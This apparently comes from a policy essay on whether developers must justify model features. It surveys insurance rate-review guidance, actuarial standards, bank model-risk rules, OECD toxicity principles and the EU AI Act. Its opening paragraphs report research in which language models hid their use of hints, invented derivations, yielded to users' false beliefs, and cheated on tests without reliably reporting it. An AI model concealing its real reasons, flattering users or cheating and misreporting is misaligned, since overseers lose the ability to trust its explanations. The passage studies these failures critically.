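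Models that use a hint to answer a question often leave it out of their explanations. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that invent a derivation to support the hinted answer. It also describes models that have the correct information but give in to a user's false belief and produce a plausible argument for it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one. The engineer in Selbst and Barocas's credit example likewise thought of her reason afterwards.

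Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study tested only one kind of hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. At other times it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This makes shortcuts harder to find, since a shortcut often lets a model answer with little reasoning.

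*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This seems reasonable, because a summary can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. But the omitted influence may be the only one that matters to a reviewer looking for shortcuts.

The institute's cheating tests, which used no planted hints, gave similar results. When asked, models did not reliably report attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would count as cheating and the model then took the action anyway, so even an accurate statement of reasons did not prevent the behaviour.

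A model's stated reason can still suggest what to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes this approach to reward models, proposing explanations for why a reward model preferred one answer to another. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model's preference differed from people's and the explanation passes an intervention test in both directions. For example, if the explanation is that the model favours confident wording, adding confidence should raise the score and removing it should lower it. Developers could test a language model's account of its own answer in the same way, by changing the factors it mentions and some that it doesn't.

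## Insurance, banking and chemical safety rules that ask for reasons

The argument's fourth premise is that developers answer truthfully about their features and their reasons. A regulator often has to take a company's word for its reasons, whereas developers can test a language model's stated reason by experiment. Regulators of insurance, banking and chemicals have asked for such reasons for years, though none of their rules goes as far as the proposed review. Outsiders know very little about how truthful the answers have been.

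### Pricing car and home insurance

American insurers usually price car and home policies with a *generalized linear model*, in which each characteristic of the customer raises or lowers the predicted cost of claims. In a common version,

predicted cost = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

If x₁ is 1 for people who park on the street and 0 for everyone else, and β₁ is 0.1, the model predicts that street parkers will cost about 10.5% more than otherwise identical customers. Insurers file these models with state regulators, who typically have to make sure that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

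Many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own. Their national association, the NAIC, therefore issued guidance in 2020 on what reviewers may want to ask insurers, and NAIC (2025) reproduces it in a manual for the staff who help states with reviews. Each item has a level. Reviewers need the level 1 items to begin, and typically request level 4 items only if they have serious concerns. Four of the items bear on reasons:

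| Item | What the reviewer obtains | Level |
|---|---|---|
| B.1.g | How the insurer selected its variables, possibly including how many it considered | 1 |
| A.4.b | How the insurer checked its data, including the data's rational relationship to the outcome | 2 |
| B.3.d | A rational explanation of why more of each variable should raise or lower the predicted cost | 3 |
| B.3.b | A list of variables the insurer considered but did not use, and why | 4 |

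Item B.3.d comes closest to a demand for a causal justification. The insurer's explanation has to go beyond correlation, and possible causes may be relevant, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If the insurer has no rational explanation for a variable, the reviewer may examine it more closely. Under the guidance, reviewers should also watch for unfamiliar variables.

Under the comments on A.4.b, for example, an insurer that uses murder or theft data to predict wind damage should give a rational explanation. The insurer could probably find one. Areas with more theft may have older and less well-maintained roofs, for instance. Theft would then be a proxy for roof condition, and the insurer could inspect roofs instead. But the guidance doesn't specify whether the reviewer should accept the proxy or insist on the inspection.

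Because B.3.d is a level 3 item, reviewers typically request it only when earlier answers make them worry that the model may break state law. They may therefore never ask for an explanation of a shortcut that doesn't raise this concern. The guidance is also written for generalized linear models, so some items may not apply to a neural network. Reviewers also have limited time, and the NAIC's staff normally review only models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors operating in at least ten states. They take on at most two new models a month from any one state.

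### The dispute over causal understanding

An earlier draft was stricter, describing the regulator as asking modellers to document their "basic, causal understanding" of how their variables relate to risk. The R Street Institute (2019), a think tank that favours limited government, replied that causality is notoriously difficult to prove and that such standards could make modelling untenable. It accepted that a model's predictions should bear some resemblance to their subject, but wanted regulators to concentrate on the rates rather than the models behind them.

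The insurers' association NAMIC objected to the draft in March 2020, arguing that the law requires correlation, not causation. It argued that courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts, and that only legislatures should ban factors that predict well. In its view, the draft was in effect a new regulation that had skipped the required procedure.

R Street objected partly to a stronger demand than the draft made. An insurer can document a basic causal understanding by writing down a plausible story, which is far easier than proving causation. NAMIC's point about authority is harder to answer, because guidance can't add a requirement that state law doesn't contain. By August 2020, the draft of NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) stated that nothing in it could change the legal standards for approving rates. It also warned that insurers with a lot of data may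 select variables that are spuriously correlated with claims. To reduce that risk, it recommended evidence that the whole pricing plan had been validated, which is closer to London's position on medical models than to a demand for reasons.

The final guidance calls for a rational explanation instead of a causal understanding, and lists causality versus correlation among topics that regulators may take up later. The change moved toward what the objectors wanted, though other comments may have contributed to it. It may make little practical difference, because it is hard to explain why more of something should raise costs without describing a cause. But an insurer no longer has to commit to a particular causal path, so the final requirement is somewhere between an intelligible reason and a plausible causal story.

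The difference matters for credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a customer's credit history. An insurer could say that people who are careful with money also drive carefully, or that people who are short of money claim for small damage that others would pay for themselves. Both explanations get the direction right, but they differ on when the link will hold. If the second is correct, the link should weaken when customers have to pay the first $1,000 of any damage themselves. A regulator who asks only why a worse credit history should mean higher costs would have to accept either explanation.

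The R Street Institute says that insurers' use of credit scores has made insurance easier to get. In the 1980s, as many as half of the drivers in some states were in residual markets, which cover people whom ordinary insurers turn away. By 2018, these markets accounted for less than 0.1% of car insurance in 34 of the 50 states. Other changes in the industry may have contributed, but the figures suggest that discarding predictive variables could make insurance harder to get. They are weaker evidence against requiring insurers to explain those variables, because an insurer that explains its credit score can keep using it.

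### What actuaries have to be able to explain

Both objectors relied on the professional rules for actuaries, who design most insurance prices. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), known as Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, allows actuaries to use a characteristic without having to "establish a cause and effect relationship" between it and the expected outcome. Actuaries can use a correlation to show that the two are related.

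The standard lets actuaries use a correlation without establishing its cause. It also lets them infer a relationship without measuring the correlation when the cause is obvious. Its example is that drivers with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are a higher risk.

A proposed revision, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2024), would move the profession closer to the insurance regulators. Under it, actuaries should have a "rational explanation" that the relationship is "not obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but would still not have to demonstrate that the relationship is causal. The board's task force was still working on the revision in 2025 (Actuarial Standards Board, 2026), and the board still listed it as a draft in June 2026, so the 2005 text seems to remain in force.

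The draft doesn't require actuaries to show this explanation to anyone. Their reports would have to disclose which characteristics they selected, but not the explanation for each. Actuaries would only have to consider keeping documentation that another actuary could assess. An honest actuary might still drop a variable if they couldn't think of any explanation for it, but somebody who wanted to keep the variable could settle for a poor explanation that probably nobody would read.

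### Credit models in banks

Bank regulators once had a similar rule for credit scoring. Under guidance from 1997, a variable was supposed to have an "understandable relationship" to creditworthiness, the standard that Grimmelmann and Westreich's mock court endorsed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew this guidance on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It also withdrew its 2011 guidance on model risk, under which banks were to document the theory and logic of a model and generally support them with published research and sound industry practice.

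The OCC and two other agencies issued a joint replacement on the same day. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that reviewing the theory behind a model "may be important for some models". For others, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

These alternatives don't explain why a variable should predict repayment, so a bank could follow the new guidance without anyone asking that question. An interpretability measure may show that a credit model relies on the applicant's web browser, but not why the browser should predict default. Comparing the model with another may show that they agree, but both may have learned the same shortcut from similar data.

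The agencies also will not criticize banks merely for failing to comply with the guidance, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It therefore leaves out the systems whose features are hardest to list, although its principles do cover an ordinary neural network that scores borrowers. In April 2026, the agencies planned to request information about how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

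The agencies attribute the new guidance to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. In its announcement, the OCC doesn't discuss how the phrase "understandable relationship" had worked in practice, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the 1997 standard had failed.

### Predicting toxicity from chemical structure

Chemical regulators use models that predict a substance's toxicity from its structure, partly to reduce animal testing. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD agreed on five principles for judging these models. Under the first four, a model should predict a defined outcome, use an unambiguous algorithm, have a stated range of chemicals to which it applies, and come with suitable measures of its accuracy. The fifth is that it should have "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

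A simple model for fish shows what such an interpretation can add. For many organic chemicals,

log(1/C) = a·log P + b,

where C is the concentration that kills half the fish, and P measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. Oil-soluble chemicals build up in cell membranes and disrupt them, which explains why a is positive. The mechanism also helps a regulator see where the equation will fail. A chemical that reacts with proteins may be much more toxic than its solubility suggests, because it harms the fish in a different way.

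According to the OECD's guidance on the principles, a model without a known mechanism can still be useful to regulators. The fifth principle is meant to make developers consider whether a mechanism exists and document what they find. On the standard reporting form for these models, developers also state whether they identified the mechanism before or after building the model.

Developers have little reason to lie on this form, because they are allowed to say they thought of the mechanism afterwards, and answering "unknown" doesn't rule the model out. If regulators rejected every model without a mechanism chosen in advance, they would exclude more bad models, but they would also give developers a reason to misreport when they thought of the mechanism. Any rule that heavily penalises a missing reason involves this trade-off.

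### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies to write technical documentation for high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. Annex IV to the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices, what the system is designed to optimize, and the relevance of its different parameters. High-risk uses include credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not pricing car insurance.

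This is closer to the record of design decisions that Selbst and Barocas want than to a causal justification. A company could explain that it included a variable because accuracy improved, which is a reason but not a causal one. "Parameters" is also ambiguous. Engineers use the word for the weights inside a network, which may number in the billions and have no individual meaning, but the legislators may have meant the factors that influence a decision.

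No company has yet had to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that amendments adopted in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Until the others follow, companies can only guess how detailed a rationale has to be.

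### How the rules compare

| Rule | Reason the company gives | If it has none | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance guidance, item B.3.d | Rational explanation beyond correlation | Closer scrutiny | States decide whether to use it |
| Actuarial Standard No. 12 | None needed beyond correlation | No consequence | In effect since 2006; revision pending |
| 1997 credit-scoring guidance | Understandable relationship to creditworthiness | Possible objection from examiners | Withdrawn in 2026 |
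| 2026 bank guidance | Review of theory, or another kind of check | No criticism for that alone | Current, not binding |
| OECD principles | Mechanism, if possible | Model may still be acceptable | Current |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Rationale for key design choices | Incomplete documentation, which breaches the Act | Applies from December 2027 |

All these rules put the burden on the company, as Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal would, but none bars a feature merely because it lacks a causal reason. Insurance regulators ask the most specific question about individual variables, but they can reject a rate only under state law, which may not require an answer. The EU's duty will be binding, but a company can probably meet it without mentioning causes.

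### What nobody has measured

There seems to be no public data on how many filings changed because of these demands or which variables companies dropped, and researchers would need both to find out whether the demands work. In insurance, the NAIC lets only regulators see its reports and its database of reviewed models. Its staff don't recommend accepting or rejecting any variable, so even the reports may not record the outcome. There seems to be no comparable evidence for credit or toxicity models.

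The rules may have had effects that no filing would show. An insurer might drop a strange variable before filing because no one in the company wants to defend it, or it might keep the variable and assign someone to write an explanation. In either case, the regulator would receive a model in which every variable has an explanation.

Researchers could use the filings that states make public to count how often an insurer withdraws a variable after a regulator asks for an explanation, and how often it supplies one and keeps using the variable. Insurers also refit their models as new claims come in, so researchers could track how long each variable's effect lasts. If explanations separate lasting relationships from temporary ones, variables with specific, testable explanations should keep their effects longer than variables with vague explanations.

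It is also unclear how many of the reasons are honest. Reviewers ask for the explanation in B.3.d after the model is finished, when the insurer already knows whether each variable raises or lowers the predicted cost. Most explanations are therefore probably written to fit a known result, and the experiments with firefighters showed that people can explain the opposite result equally well. Such an explanation may still be true. But if software picked the variable because it improved the fit, that was the insurer's actual reason for using it, and the insurer has to come up with another one to satisfy B.3.d.

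Insurers and banks often buy scores from outside vendors, who may keep their methods secret, so the company that has to give a reason sometimes doesn't know it. The insurance guidance suggests getting the name of an expert at the vendor whom the regulator can question. Under the bank guidance, banks are expected to understand a vendor's model even if they never receive its code or data. A bank may still repeat the vendor's explanation sincerely without knowing whether it is right.

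### Disclosing how many variables the company tried

Item B.3.b is partly a safeguard against searching through many variables until one happens to fit. The guidance gives the example of a company that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. If the company had tested only that variable, a result this strong would occur by chance once in 1,000 times. If it tested 1,000 useless and independent variables, the probability that at least one did this well is

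1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

To keep the probability of any false positive below 5%, the reviewer could divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 1,000 and require a p-value below 0.00005. This threshold is stricter than necessary because similar variables overlap. If the 1,000 variables amounted to 100 independent ones, the probability of getting at least one p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance would be about 10%. The reviewer can't interpret the p-value without knowing how many variables the company tried.

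A company can easily understate the number of variables it tried. It may count one variable where it tried ten ways of dividing customers into age groups, or leave out what a colleague tested last year. The guidance makes the number harder to check because it places the full list of rejected variables at level 4, and the description reviewers get at the start need not include a number. An automatic log from the modelling software would be more reliable than the company's recollection. NAMIC complained that the draft caricatured insurers as cherry-picking random correlations, and said that they normally vet their variables. If they do, most insurers should have little to lose by showing regulators such a log.

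Correcting for the number of features tried protects against chance correlations, but not against shortcuts, which can be real correlations in the data that don't hold elsewhere. In the earlier example of two hospitals, disease rates in patients with and without a watermark differ by about 19 standard errors. The watermark would therefore pass even if the developer had tried a billion features, although it will stop predicting disease outside those hospitals.

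The number of candidate features tested is also hard to define for a neural network, because training adjusts all the features together instead of testing each one and keeping the best. Developers could report how many networks they trained and how many features they inspected before writing their justifications. This would help a reviewer judge whether they had picked the features that were easiest to explain.

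### Stating the reason before fitting the model

A company could also write down its reason for each variable, and the direction of the effect it expects, before fitting the model. At the rates assumed earlier, this would screen out about half the spurious features that pass when only a reason is required. A regulator could check a whole model by asking an actuary who hasn't seen the results to predict the direction for 20 variables. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

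The prediction has to come before anyone sees the result, which is difficult in insurance. Most companies have priced policies for years and know from older models whether the common variables raise or lower predicted risk. An actuary who has read other insurers' filings could score 20 out of 20 from memory. The test is therefore most informative for new variables, which reviewers should also watch for under the guidance. A dated prediction is also weak evidence if the company already had the data and could have looked at it, so it would be better for regulators to ask companies to predict patterns in next year's claims.

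Developers can't justify learned features in advance, because the features don't exist until training has produced them. They can't explain why a faint haze should indicate disease if they don't know the network will use one. But they can state beforehand what should not affect the diagnosis, such as the hospital, the scanner or the letters on the film. If the trained network then responds to one of these, they can't easily claim that they expected it all along. They could also train the network on half the data, write their explanations of its features, and predict what a study on new patients would show for each feature.

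### Checking the answers

Companies will find it harder to give false reasons if someone with enough skill and independence can dispute them. In the 2026 bank guidance, the agencies describe such "effective challenge" as the work of objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The agencies also warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. But both groups usually work for the same bank, which profits if the model goes into use.

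State insurance regulators are independent of the companies and can share what they learn. The NAIC's staff used to prepare reports comparing an insurer's models in different states, but now do so only when they have time. Similar comparisons could reveal an insurer that explains the same variable differently to different states, or gives the same explanation after the variable's effect has changed direction.

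Reviewers can more easily check whether a company has listed its features than whether it believes its reasons. Under item B.2.e, a level 2 item, they can obtain every coefficient they need to calculate the model's prediction for any real or hypothetical customer. They can then change one characteristic at a time and see the effect, so an insurer can't conceal that its model relies on where people park. A reviewer can't do this with a neural network by reading its documentation, because it has too many weights to follow by hand. The developer would have to let the reviewer run the network on inputs the reviewer chooses, including a healthy patient's X-ray with the watermark added.
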